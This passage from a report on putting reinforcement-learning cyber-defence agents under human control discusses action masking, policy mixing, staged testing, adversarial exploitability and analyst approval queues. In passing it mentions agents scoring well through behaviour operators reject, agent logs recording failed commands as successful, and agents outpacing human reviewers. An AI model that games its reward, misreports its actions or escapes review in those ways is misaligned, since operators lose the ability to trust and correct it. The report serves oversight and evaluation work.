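With γ close to 1, the agent then loses almost exactly as much reward for removing a decoy as it gained for placing it. A bonus of this form doesn't change which policy is best, while other bonuses can. Bates and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether engineers can construct a suitable Φ when the defender sees only part of the network.

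### Demonstrations and comparisons

Experienced analysts often recognise a good response but can't give it a numerical value, so they can demonstrate it instead. Operators defend a simulated network while software records what they saw and did. Engineers then train a policy to make the operators' actions more probable in similar situations. This gives the agent a sensible starting point, which reinforcement learning can improve. On its own, imitation also copies the operators' mistakes, and it leaves the agent without guidance once its own error leads to a situation that no operator encountered.

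Comparisons ask less of operators. An analyst watches recordings of two responses to the same attack and picks the better one. Engineers then fit a model that gives each recording a reward, R, so that the probability of preferring recording A to recording B is

1 / (1 + e^−(R_A − R_B))

If A scores one point higher, operators should prefer it about 73% of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95%. After enough comparisons, engineers use the fitted model as the training reward.

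A recording shows an outage but not the intrusion it prevented, so analysts could teach an agent to intervene too rarely. Because the network is simulated, engineers can reduce this problem by showing analysts what the attacker was doing and what would have happened if the agent had waited.

Researchers have used both methods in other fields, including robotics and driving, but much less in cyber defence. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* lists learning from human feedback as future work, so a unit that tries either method should treat it as an experiment.

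### Forbidding actions

Some limits should be absolute. If an agent must never restore the file server while staff are dispatching supplies, a large penalty isn't enough, because the agent may still restore it when the expected reward outweighs the penalty. Action masking gives the forbidden action a probability of zero and scales up the probabilities of the others. If engineers mask isolation in the policy that put 0.6 on removing a process, 0.3 on isolating the server and 0.1 on everything else, the probability of removal rises to 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86, and that of everything else rises to about 0.14.

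Masking may also help the agent learn, since the agent spends less time on useless actions. Frazer-Nash reports that the engineering company BMT saw considerable benefits from masking in a simulated ship's control system. The results from CAGE 2 are mixed. Kiely and colleagues compared the competition's entries, one of which combined masking with PPO, a common RL algorithm. Against an attacker that explored the network methodically, it scored about −6.5 over 30 steps, while a similar entry without masking scored −8.0. Against an attacker that headed straight for the operational server, the two scored about the same over 100 steps. The entries probably differed in other ways too. Lohn and colleagues add that the winning entry considered only 36 of the well over 100 actions available, so an agent can score well with a small set of actions.

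VIRA, the "cyber first aid" agent, was due to be the first in ARCD to apply rules of engagement by changing which actions it selects. The written permissions from the previous section can be built into the software in this way.

A mask prevents the agent from taking a particular action, but the agent may cause the same harm another way. If it can't isolate the file server, it might block all traffic to that part of the network. Operators should therefore describe the outcome they want to prevent, such as staff losing access to their files during the day, and engineers should mask every action that would cause it. Engineers should also apply the mask during training, or the agent may learn a plan that depends on an action it won't have.

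### Adjusting an agent after training

Priorities can change faster than engineers can retrain an agent. The depot may usually care mainly about keeping its servers running, but on the eve of a secret operation it may care more about keeping its records confidential. In *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, Dena Mujtaba and colleagues at the research company Kitware tried to adjust a trained defender without retraining it.

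They added three kinds of server to CAGE 2, for authentication, a database and a website's front end. They then left these servers out of the agent's reward, so that it had no reason to protect them. An operator's priority could be any of three properties:

- Confidentiality depends on the authentication and database servers.
- Integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the data, depends on the authentication and front-end servers.
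- Availability depends on all three.

The method builds a second policy, called the alignment policy, directly from these priorities. At each step, software scores every possible action by how much it would immediately help each chosen property. Restoring a compromised database server, for example, scores well on confidentiality. The software then calculates the distance, d, between the action's scores and the best attainable scores, as the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. Each action gets a probability proportional to e^−d, so three actions at distances 0, 1 and 2 would get about 67%, 24% and 9%.

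The adjusted agent mixes the two policies:

π = (1 − α)π_RL + απ_align

Here π_RL is the trained policy, π_align is the alignment policy, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that the operator could set. Suppose the database server appears to be compromised. The trained policy gives restoring it a probability of 0.1, because it gets no reward for doing so, while the alignment policy gives it 0.7. With α at 0.5, the combined probability is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.4. Raising α to 0.8 would raise the probability to 0.58.

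This makes a weighted random choice at every step about which policy acts. The setting changes the odds but guarantees nothing, so it can't replace a mask. Two sensible plans can also interfere with each other. If one policy would watch an intruder for several steps and the other would restore the machine at once, mixing them may spoil the first plan and delay the second.

Mujtaba and colleagues also tested an adaptive version. If the agent observes that an attacker has affected any server relevant to the priority, α becomes 1 and the alignment policy takes over. Otherwise, α is 0 and the trained policy acts alone.

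### What the adjustment achieved and what it cost

The researchers compared these methods with reward shaping, which retrains the agent with a bonus for protecting the chosen property. They multiplied the bonus by a weight, λ, of up to 3. For each method, they averaged the results of five trained agents over 100 games, on networks of 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts. The table gives the results when confidentiality was the priority and the attacker targeted the three kinds of server. Each cell shows the figure for 16 hosts, then the figure for 61. Resilience drop measures the damage to those servers, with confidentiality making up 60% of the measure.

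| Agent | Steps with an aligned action | CAGE 2 reward | Resilience drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors only, never acts | 0% / 0% | −3,199 / −9,248 | 0.61 / 0.63 |
| Trained policy, unadjusted | 0% / 0% | −588 / −2,358 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 53% / 50% | −991 / −4,560 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
| Alignment policy only, α = 1 | 100% / 100% | −3,648 / −16,992 | 0.27 / 0.31 |
| Adaptive | 52% / 52% | −970 / −4,332 | 0.28 / 0.32 |
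| Reward shaping, λ = 3 | 90% / 6% | −723 / −4,028 | 0.27 / 0.35 |

An equal mixture roughly halved the damage to the protected servers, but the agent's losses on its original task rose by 69% on the small network and 93% on the large one. Giving the alignment policy full control protected the servers hardly any better, and the agent then did worse on its original task than one that only watched. Operators who can set the mixture should therefore be wary of giving the alignment policy full control.

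The unadjusted policy never chose an aligned action and the alignment policy always did, so an equal mixture would choose aligned actions about 50% of the time on a network of any size. The resilience figures are therefore better evidence than the percentages of aligned actions. They remained good for confidentiality as the network grew, but were poor for integrity, where an equal mixture reduced the drop only from 0.61 to 0.53 on 16 hosts and made no difference on 61 hosts.

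Reward shaping worked better on the smallest network, where it gave similar protection at a lower cost. As the network grew, the reward-shaped agent's share of aligned actions fell from 90% to 72%, 55% and finally 6%. Mujtaba and colleagues suspect that the bonus became too rare or too diluted for the agent to learn from, since the number of possible actions had risen from 178 to 673. On 61 hosts, the agent still gave some protection for confidentiality, reducing the resilience drop to 0.35, but none for availability. The researchers trained agents for longer on larger networks but kept the other training settings the same, so better tuning might make the method work there.

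The adaptive version scored about 0.52, barely higher than the roughly 0.51 of a fixed equal mixture. Its main advantage is that it loses almost no reward when the priority servers are safe. Against an attacker that ignored those servers on the 16-host network, its reward was −731, compared with −729 for the unadjusted agent and −804 for the equal mixture. But when availability was the priority on 61 hosts, its reward fell to −17,074, far below the −9,248 of the agent that only monitored.

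The adaptive version also reacts late. If an attacker compromises the database server at one step, the agent detects this and switches to the alignment policy only at the next. That delay may not matter much for availability, because staff can get a server running again, but it can matter a great deal for confidentiality, because nobody can make data secret again once an intruder has copied it. The researchers suggest changing policies at early signs of an attack, which would reduce the delay but presumably cause more false alarms. The attackers in their tests also followed fixed strategies, whereas a real attacker could trigger the switch on purpose.

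No operators took part in this study, and the researchers set the priorities and chose α themselves. They demonstrated a control that operators could use, but did not test whether it helps operators judge how much to trust the agent. It could even make that harder, because an agent at α = 0.8 behaves differently from the same agent at 0, and an analyst's months of experience with one setting may be a poor guide to the other. A unit that wants such a control would do better to offer two or three named settings, such as "keep services running" and "protect records", than a continuous dial. Engineers could then test each setting, and operators could learn how the agent behaves in each.

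## Test the agent with operators before granting authority

An agent's score in simulation only describes how it behaves in the simulator, even if engineers run it through thousands of simulated attacks overnight. An organisation should therefore grant authority in stages, each in conditions closer to those of the network the agent will defend. Operators should take part in every stage, and an agent that performs badly should return to an earlier one.

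| Stage | What operators do | What permits the next stage | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Suggest scenarios and judge recordings | The agent beats both a simple rule and doing nothing | It scores well through behaviour that operators reject |
| Emulated network (real software on virtual machines) | Defend the same network against the same attacks | The agent keeps its advantage while users are working | False alerts lead to needless outages |
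| Hardware rig | Carry out normal duties on the equipment and practise stopping the agent | Operators can stop every action and undo those meant to be reversible | An action fails or has an unexpected side effect |
| Shadow running | Decide for themselves, then review disagreements | The agent makes few serious errors, including in busy periods | It chooses an action that would have stopped the mission |
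| Recommendations only | Accept or reject each proposal | Operators decide better with the agent than without it | Operators approve its mistakes |
| Limited authority | Review what the agent did | Harmful actions stay below an agreed limit | The agent exceeds the limit |

Going back does not always require retraining. If the agent chose well but the firewall did not carry out its command, engineers can repair the connection and repeat the stage. A retrained agent, however, should start again in simulation.

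Someone other than the developers should set the pass marks, before anyone sees the results. Lohn and colleagues report that developers need guidance on acceptance thresholds, and that tests must satisfy people with competing interests. At the depot, the dispatch office may care most about outages and the security team about missed intruders. ARCD kept evaluation separate from Frazer-Nash's work on agents by giving it to the defence company QinetiQ and a partner.

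### Why simulated success may not carry over

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when an agent trained in simulation operates on a real system. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 experts to divide its causes into two groups. The virtualisation gap arises because the simulated machines, users and attackers differ from real ones. The modelling gap arises from how engineers turn a network into observations, actions, time steps and rewards.

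If the depot's simulator has no weekly backup, the agent never learns what one looks like, which is a virtualisation problem. Modelling problems are less obvious. Some simulators give the agent a direct observation that a server is compromised, which workshop participants called "magic" because no monitoring tool could supply it. Many also make the attacker and defender take turns, whereas on a real network an intruder keeps working during the hour it takes to restore a server.

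Operators can find some of these faults before training starts. Engineers can show them the agent's list of observations and ask which ones an analyst could get during a night shift and how late they would arrive. Engineers can also ask how long each action takes and how often it fails.

The size of the gap depends on how closely the two environments match. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, moved trained policies between four cyber platforms without retraining them. Policies kept their full performance where the environments were closely aligned. In a harder transfer, their win rate fell from 60.5% to 45.2%. These were attack agents, so the figures are only a rough guide to how much performance a defender would lose.

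More varied training can help agents defend unfamiliar networks. *AI vs. AI* (Miles, 2024) describes how the company Trustworthy AI used GPT-4 to generate 80 network layouts averaging 24 computers each. Its agents did better on unfamiliar networks as the number of training layouts rose. The company also designed its simulator and emulator together to use the same actions, and has transferred agents from one to the other. Developers accept a sim-to-real gap because training in simulation was more than 1,000 times faster than training on a real system.

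Even in the simulator, evaluators need more evidence than an average reward before moving to the next stage. Hicks and colleagues advise training several agents with different random seeds, since the same method can produce a good agent in one run and a poor one in the next. They also recommend recording which machines the attacker reached and where the defender acted, information that operators can interpret.

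### An agent meets 37 machines and their users

The most informative public test on an emulated network had discouraging results. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained RL defenders in simulation and then ran them on a network of 37 virtual machines. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, while simulated staff exchanged emails and opened files. The defender could isolate a machine or shut it down. At each step it received a penalty for every machine the attacker controlled and every machine the defender had isolated or shut down.

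The researchers trained one RL agent without false alerts and another with a small share of false and missing alerts. They compared both with a simple rule that acted on every alert, with doing nothing, and with five people experienced in log analysis. The table shows the average cost with simulated staff at work, where lower is better.

| Defender | Attacker taking the quickest route | Attacker exploring more widely |
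|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| RL agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| RL agent trained with false and missing alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |

The better RL agent beat the rule against both attackers. But against the more direct attacker, it did twice as much harm as doing nothing because it kept disabling healthy machines. It would have been worth switching on only if the intrusion had counted about 3.4 times as much. The people who depend on the network should decide whether it should count that much.

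People did far better than the agents, mainly because they ignored false alerts. The size of their advantage is uncertain because only three people faced one attacker and two faced the other. The advantage did not come from better tools, since they had only a log dashboard and a web form.

The agents would have looked much better in a test without simulated staff. The staff's ordinary work raised the better agent's cost against the direct attacker by about 80%. The researchers had trained that agent with a false-alert rate of 1% for each type of attack step they tracked, but the measured rate with staff present was 3.3%. Measuring that rate on the real network before training would take little effort.

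The test also uncovered faults that no simulator would have revealed:

- Isolating a machine stopped it from sending alerts, so the agent could no longer see what was happening there.
- Simulated staff switched machines back on after the agent had shut them down, until the researchers prevented it.
- Some commands failed because a queue was full, but the agent's records listed them as successful.
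- The attacking software broke, and the researchers at first credited the defenders with stopping it. They discovered the mistake only when they compared the agents with doing nothing.

An experienced analyst might have predicted the first two. The last is a good reason to run the attacker alone at regular intervals, which the researchers then did daily. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that RL has potential here but their approach is still far from practical for a real organisation.

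### From PrimAITE to PalisAIDE

ARCD's main evaluation moved an agent between two of ARCD's own environments, PrimAITE and PalisAIDE. PrimAITE is a training simulator that QinetiQ released publicly in February 2024 (QinetiQ, 2024). PalisAIDE is more realistic. Frazer-Nash describes it as a full virtual range on a cloud platform, and it can also include hardware. Both environments represented a military communications network with several kinds of user and two types of attacker.

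Applied Data Science Partners, BMT and Frazer-Nash trained the agents. QinetiQ reported in April 2025 that it evaluated them in PrimAITE and took the best one on to PalisAIDE. It used mission success criteria, which measure how well the defender allows users to achieve their objectives, rather than relying on reward. Each type of user had four objectives. An agent might therefore do well for one type of user and badly for another, which a single score would hide.

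The evaluators compared mission success in a network with no attack and no defender, in one under attack, and in one where the agent tried to recover from the attack. They also ran the agent without an attack to see whether it did harm, and varied the scenario to see how well its behaviour generalised. The test without an attack deserves particular attention because most nights at the depot pass without one.

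The transfer exposed differences in how the two environments were configured, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. Its account includes no scores, so it is better evidence for the method than for the agent's performance. Hicks and colleagues cite a separate report that the transfer had some success but was a significant engineering challenge. ARCD also put agents on hardware, including the ship's control system and VIRA's drone. For the ship, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory wrote a software layer between the agent and the equipment to reduce the mismatch.

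Operators need much more from an agent than mission success. Lohn and colleagues identified six further requirements in interviews with experts. The right-hand column lists ways the depot could test each one.

| Requirement | What it means | A test at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | The agent copes as threats change | Use an attack technique that was absent from training |
| Auditability | Logs record its decisions and the reasons for them | Ask someone who was absent to reconstruct the night from the logs |
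| Directability | Operators can redirect or stop it | Order it to stop halfway through a series of actions |
| Observability | Operators have accurate, current information about the situation and its performance | Pause the exercise and ask the analyst what it has changed |
| Security | Nobody can steal, leak or compromise it | Let a security team try to copy or alter it |
| Transferability | It works on networks that differ from its training | Add ten machines and remove a server |

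The auditability test is hard for an RL agent to pass. A log can record the observation, the probabilities and the chosen action, but none of these explains to an investigator why the agent chose that action. An explanation that engineers generate afterwards may be easier to read but may not reflect what the policy computed. The depot should at least be able to replay a logged observation through the same version of the agent and get the same probabilities.

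### Training an attacker against the agent

A fixed set of test attackers can make a weak defender look strong. According to *Beyond CAGE* (2022), the original CAGE contests scored each defender against three set attackers. The first contest's winner trained a separate policy against each of two known attackers and a third to choose between them. Lohn and colleagues found that the CAGE 2 winner also had separate networks for the two possible attackers. This is a sensible way to win a contest, but a real intruder may not resemble either attacker.

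Exploitability measures how much an attacker gains by adapting to a particular defender. Engineers freeze the defender's policy so that it cannot learn, then train a new attacker against it. The new attacker is called an approximate best response, because training may not find the strongest attack possible. Exploitability is the difference between two payoffs against the same defender:

exploitability = payoff to the new attacker − payoff to the current attacker

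If the current attacker earns 20 points and the new one earns 55, the defender's exploitability is 35.

The defence company BAE Systems applied this test to the CAGE 2 contest for ARCD. Frazer-Nash reports that the winning defender was highly exploitable, and that attackers trained by machine learning posed a greater threat to defenders than the contest's scripted attackers did. Anyone who chose the winner would therefore have picked an agent that a determined opponent could learn to beat.

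BAE then tried to make defenders harder to exploit. Its method trains successive generations of attackers and defenders, records how each pair performs, and calculates how often to use each defender. Suppose defender A loses 2 points to one attacker and 10 to another, while defender B loses 8 and 4. Using A a third of the time and B the rest loses an average of 6 points to either attacker, compared with up to 10 for A alone or 8 for B alone.

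In CAGE 2, BAE's method reduced exploitability from 39.52 to −12.50, which Miles reports as the attacker being unable to win. In PrimAITE, with a different kind of attacker, exploitability fell by 81%. These are large improvements, but the negative figure also shows a weakness in the test. A true best response can never do worse than the current attacker, because it could copy that attacker's tactics. A result below zero therefore means that the search missed at least one better attack, and a longer search might find others.

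An agent that switches between defender policies at random is harder for an intruder to predict, but also harder for the analyst. Operators should test the mixture they will work with, because experience with defender A alone could mislead them about how the mixture behaves.

Human attackers can try things that a simulated attacker has no action for, such as phoning the help desk to have a server reconnected. Frazer-Nash's newsletter describes a plan for Accenture to spend five days attacking Trustworthy AI's agent, in what would be ARCD's first human red-team exercise. A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses. The depot's own analysts should help plan such an exercise because they know which habits and exceptions an intruder could abuse.

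### Shadow running and recommendations

In shadow running, the agent receives live data and chooses actions, but software records its choices instead of carrying them out. The agent has to handle the depot's real backups, faulty sensors and forgetful staff for the first time, and its mistakes do no damage.

Analysts should record their own decisions before they see the agent's, or they may simply agree with it. Because analysts are sometimes wrong, reviewers should then judge each disagreement on its merits, without knowing which choice came from the agent. The reviewers should also check a sample of agreements, since the analyst and the agent may have missed the same intruder.

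An overall agreement rate can be misleading. Suppose the depot handles 2,000 alerts, and the analysts and the agent each isolate a machine in response to 40 of them, but both isolate the same machine in only 10 cases. They agree on 1,940 alerts, or 97%, but on only 10 of the 70 alerts (14%) where at least one of them acted. The evaluators should therefore report results separately for each kind of action.

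However long shadow running lasts, it can't show what would have followed from the agent's choice when the analyst chose differently. If the agent would have isolated the file server but the analyst kept monitoring, everything the agent observes afterwards is a consequence of the analyst's decision. Engineers can replay the case on the emulated network, but this brings back some of the sim-to-real gap. Commercial security software may also block an intruder by itself, so the record should distinguish its actions from the analyst's.

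A month of shadow running may also include no serious attack. The depot can have a friendly team attack the live network within agreed limits, or combine real background activity with attacks on the emulated copy.

Once the agent makes recommendations, evaluators are testing the analyst and the agent together. An agent that passed every earlier stage can still fail here if analysts approve its rare errors or waste time disputing its correct recommendations. In exercises on the emulated network, evaluators can plant wrong recommendations and count how many the analysts accept. In addition to any trust questionnaire, they should compare the team's results with those of analysts working alone.

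Exercises against people make this comparison more realistic because human opponents can change their plans. In *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, Blakely, Billings and colleagues evaluated a prototype agent in Estonia in 2022 by how much it contributed to operators' effectiveness. Six teams monitored simulated power grids and pursued objectives that included stopping the other teams from achieving theirs.

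### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

Military aviation has taken RL agents further through these stages than cyber defence has. DARPA, the US military's research agency, began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop aircraft autonomy that pilots would trust. In the programme's simulated contest in August 2020, an RL agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. However, the agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, the aviation equivalent of a magic observation, and it made head-on gun attacks that safety rules forbid in training flights.

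The programme then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that software can fly. Agents first flew it in December 2022. In 2023 they fought simulated dogfights against a crewed F-16, starting with defensive manoeuvres before progressing to attacks. Officials declined to say who won. Safety pilots aboard could switch the agent off, but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA said in April 2024 that the team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

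A network defender could copy the gradual build-up and the frequent corrections between flights. The safety pilot is harder to copy, because that pilot is an expert who has only one aircraft to watch and has practised taking over, while the depot's analyst has a queue of alerts. If an agent passes its trials supervised by a dedicated specialist, the unit should either provide a specialist in service or repeat the trials with its normal night shift.

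DARPA studied pilots' trust separately, in an L-29 training jet at the University of Iowa. A safety pilot in the front seat followed the agent's cues, so the agent seemed to the rear pilot to be flying. The rear pilot had a battle-management task. Researchers recorded the pilot's physiological responses and compared how often the pilot looked outside to check on the aircraft with how much time the pilot spent on the task. DARPA's March 2021 announcement described this method but gave no results.

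How much pilots look outside is a measure of how much they rely on the agent. To judge whether that reliance is appropriate, researchers would also need the agent's error rate in the same manoeuvres.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in tests and none causes harm. If each action has the same probability p of causing harm, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is

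(1 − p)³⁰⁰

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.01, so the unit can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. At 50 actions a day, a rate of 1% would still mean a harmful action every two days. Ruling out much rarer errors, such as the one-in-20,000 error discussed earlier, takes tens of thousands of error-free trials.

A shorter record leaves more uncertainty. If no safety pilot had taken over during any of the 21 X-62A flights, the true rate of takeovers could still have been as high as 13% of flights. A single harmful action among the depot's 300 would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%, so one failure does not necessarily mean that the agent is bad. Reviewers should look at what went wrong before they judge the agent.

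These limits assume that each trial adds new information. If the evaluators replay 10 recorded attacks 30 times each, and the agent responds to each recording the same way every time, they have 10 independent trials instead of 300. The upper limit is then about 26%. Evaluators should therefore report the number of different attacks and network conditions beside the total number of trials.

The assumption fails against an adaptive attacker, who does not pick situations at random. If the agent makes a disastrous choice in one of every 1,000 situations, there is a 74% chance that 300 random trials will include no such situation. An intruder can probe the network, watch how the agent responds and look for a situation that makes it fail. Once they find one, they can repeat it, which makes further failures more likely. The failure rate under attack could then be close to 100%, even if the 300 trials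 were run properly and showed no failures.

More random trials are a slow way to find such a weakness, so the unit should spend part of its testing budget on attackers that search for it, both people and trained agents. If these attackers fail to break the agent, the unit still can't calculate the agent's chance of withstanding the next one, because nobody knows how good that attacker will be. An agent that has passed every stage should therefore still keep its hourly cap on isolations, enforced by software that the agent cannot change.

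## Divide the work during an incident

A table of permissions is enough to govern an agent when little is happening, but during an attack, an agent following that table sends a stream of messages to one analyst who has other alerts to handle. How much the analyst can contribute then depends on how many answers the agent needs and what it does while it waits for them.

### One incident under four arrangements

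Suppose the alert about the depot's file server arrives at two in the morning, and the agent's policy selects isolation. The agent and the analyst could share the work in four ways:

| Arrangement | What the agent does | What the analyst has to do | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Suggests isolating the server | Investigate, decide and enter the command | The intruder spreads during the investigation |
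| Acts after approval | Prepares the command and waits | Judge each request, usually from a short summary | The analyst approves out of habit, or nobody answers |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces that it will isolate the server in two minutes | Notice the message and decide in time | The two minutes pass before anyone reads it |
| Acts and reports | Isolates the server immediately | Read the report later and undo any mistake | A needless isolation lasts until somebody reads the report |

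If the analyst doesn't answer, a server waiting for approval stays connected, which helps an intruder, while a server with a veto window goes offline, which stops a legitimate backup. The depot should choose between approval and a veto window based on which result it would prefer when the analyst is busy.

Recommendations require the most attention from the analyst, which is worthwhile only if the analyst investigates them. Copying the suggested command into a terminal without investigating has the same effect as approving it, but takes longer. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, participants sorted alerts with an AI tool in a simulated security operations centre. The wording of the tool's explanations and the frequency of its high-confidence alerts could lead them towards over-reliance or lasting scepticism.

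A veto window may not stop an action for long if the agent chooses afresh at every step. Suppose the analyst vetoes the isolation, but the policy still gives it a probability of 0.3. If the alerts don't change, the agent will announce the isolation again after about three more steps on average. Engineers should therefore mask a vetoed action for a fixed time or until new evidence arrives, so that the analyst doesn't have to keep vetoing it.

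An agent that acts and reports needs no attention at the time, but an analyst who may have to take over needs to know what it has changed. Hauptman (2025), in *A Human-AI Teaming Approach to Closing the Talent Gap in Critical Infrastructure*, reviews research on this problem. Agents that need too much oversight can add to people's workload and stress, while a very autonomous agent can leave them unable to correct a serious error. In one study Hauptman cites, participants wanted a network agent to use the team's existing channels because separate updates would add to an already demanding job.

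### What happens after hundreds of approvals

The best field evidence on repeated approval comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The changes had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period.

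The drop in comments makes it more likely that reviewers were looking less closely, although the approval rate could also have risen because they had learned what the agents do well. Reviews took 3.5 times as long to come back, which the study interprets as more time in a queue and less time spent inspecting. An analyst who has seconds to decide could form this habit faster than a code reviewer, who usually has hours, but nobody has measured that.

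Operators who put in effort can still miss faults if their checks are too generic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of producing evidence that would expose a fault. At the depot, a generic check would be to confirm that the file server is online and its antivirus software is running. Both would probably be true whether the cause was an intruder or a backup. A better check is whether anyone had scheduled a backup for two in the morning.

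That schedule has to come from a source other than the agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that keeping a human in the loop is meaningful only if that person can independently see what is happening in it. The crew that shot down the Tornado approved a launch based on almost nothing but the software's classification, and an analyst who reads only the agent's summary is in much the same position.

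### How many requests one analyst can answer

Suppose requests reach the analyst at an average rate of 60 an hour, and each takes 40 seconds on average to judge. The analyst can handle 90 an hour, so a third of the hour is free, which looks comfortable. However, requests don't arrive at neat intervals, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest standard model of a queue, both the gaps between requests and the handling times vary randomly, following exponential distributions. The mean time from a request to its answer is then

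1 / (90 − 60) hours = 120 seconds

The analyst spends 40 of those seconds on the request itself. For the other 80, it waits behind earlier ones. The share of requests that get an answer within t seconds is

1 − e^(−t/120)

For a 30-second veto window, this gives about 22%. The agent would carry out the other 78% of its actions before the analyst had finished judging them. The procedures might describe the analyst as on the loop, but for most actions the agent would simply act and report.

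| Requests an hour | Mean time to an answer | Answered within 30 seconds | Answered within 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 51 seconds | 44% | 90% |
| 40 | 72 seconds | 34% | 81% |
| 60 | 2 minutes | 22% | 63% |
| 80 | 6 minutes | 8% | 28% |
| 90 | The queue grows without limit | – | – |

The wait grows much faster than the workload. Going from 60 to 80 requests an hour increases the work by a third but triples the mean time to an answer. A unit that tests an agent on ordinary nights could easily miss how close it is to the load at which waits rise sharply.

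At 60 requests an hour, a second analyst reduces the mean time to answer from 120 seconds to 45, but the pair still answer only about 48% of requests within 30 seconds. That window is too short because the average request takes 40 seconds to judge. Even an analyst with no queue would answer only 53% in time. The depot's two-minute window for its file server is more realistic. If server requests are rare and the analyst drops everything else to deal with them, the analyst would answer about 95% in time, however long the ordinary queue was.

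The model is too pessimistic in assuming that the analyst works through every request in turn, including those whose windows have already closed. Discarding expired requests would help. But the model is too optimistic in assuming that the analyst never tires or leaves the desk, and that requests arrive independently, when a real attack would set off many at once. If 50 requests arrive within ten minutes, the analyst can answer about 15 in that time. Clearing the other 35 would take another 23 minutes, even if the attack had stopped.

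Organisations should also compare agents by how much review they need, because agents with nearly equal accuracy can differ in this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 points when they worked alone. To reach a reliability target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the second 29.6%. If two defensive agents with those review rates each proposed 150 actions an hour, they would send the analyst about 59 and 44 requests an hour. The mean time to an answer would be 115 seconds for the first agent and 79 seconds for the second.

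### Whether human approval can scale

Several recent works argue that human approval cannot keep up with agents. In LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), an opinion piece from Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research, Stuart Nelson of the innovation company Plexal calls human oversight a necessary but temporary safeguard. He argues that it suits slow, low-risk work and may not scale to agents that act faster than people can respond. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents outpace their reviewers, and warns that it can begin long before anything visibly fails. Adding agents makes the problem worse. If five agents defended a network together, as in CAGE 4, and each sent 18 requests an hour, the total would be 90 an hour, which one analyst cannot sustain.

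AI agents currently depend heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed AI agent systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. An agent that defends a network all night takes far more than ten steps.

The arithmetic rules out asking a person to approve everything, but it is a much weaker argument for removing the person, because an organisation can change both the number of requests and the time available to answer them.

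Lohn and colleagues suggested slowing the network to gain time. An intruder who can copy files from the depot's server at 100 megabytes a second can take 40 gigabytes of records in under seven minutes. If the agent limits the server to 5 megabytes a second, the same theft takes more than two hours. Staff will complain about slow files, but they can still work, and the analyst has time to investigate properly. Slowing the network doesn't help against malware that destroys a machine within seconds of reaching it.

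Grouping requests that have a common cause reduces the number of decisions. Suppose the 60 hourly requests fall into groups of three, and the analyst needs 60 seconds to judge a group instead of 120 seconds to judge its three requests separately. The analyst is then busy for 20 minutes an hour instead of 40. The risk is that one click now approves three actions, so a mistaken grouping does three times the harm. The software should separate any machine that differs from the rest of its group, such as a mission server in a list of office laptops.

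The depot can also reserve its analyst for decisions that are slow or hard to reverse. If 50 of the 60 requests are to block single connections, and each block expires automatically, the agent can make those blocks and report them. With ten requests an hour left, the analyst would answer 93% of them within two minutes. Somebody still has to read the agent's reports, but they can wait for a quiet hour, and reading a sample may be enough. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found in a simulation that sending a reviewer every action was less safe than sending a selection, although this follows from its assumption about how quickly the reviewer tires.

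It is difficult to select which decisions an agent should escalate to an operator. Nelson wants systems that escalate decisions "only when it truly matters", but an agent that misreads a situation may also misjudge whether it matters, and the policy's probabilities are no guide to this. Engineers are working on agents that recognise the limits of what they know, such as one the company Advai built for ARCD, which recommends actions and takes its own uncertainty about the network into account. Frazer-Nash reports that it coped with up to 118 attacks in a single simulated episode. Until such methods have worked on real networks, it is safer to select decisions by type of action, so that restoring the file server always needs approval, however certain the agent is.

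Selection by rule also changes who exercises judgement. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS at the US National Defense University, argues that greater autonomy moves human judgement from the moment of action into design and policy, and that it can become harder to tell who is responsible. An officer writing a rule in advance can think it through more carefully than an analyst handling an incident at two in the morning. But the officer can't know that, months later, a server will hold the only copy of an evacuation plan. The analyst on duty might know, which is a good reason to let the analyst override the rule.

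Supervising agents also takes staff time, which plans tend to leave out. *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations* lists 29 functions of a security operations centre and finds that many already require close attention, slow thinking or joint decisions. It proposes a thirtieth, overseeing the agents. If the depot introduces an agent so that it needs one fewer analyst, it should first subtract the hours spent on oversight from the hours it expects to save.

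### Changing the arrangement as the incident develops

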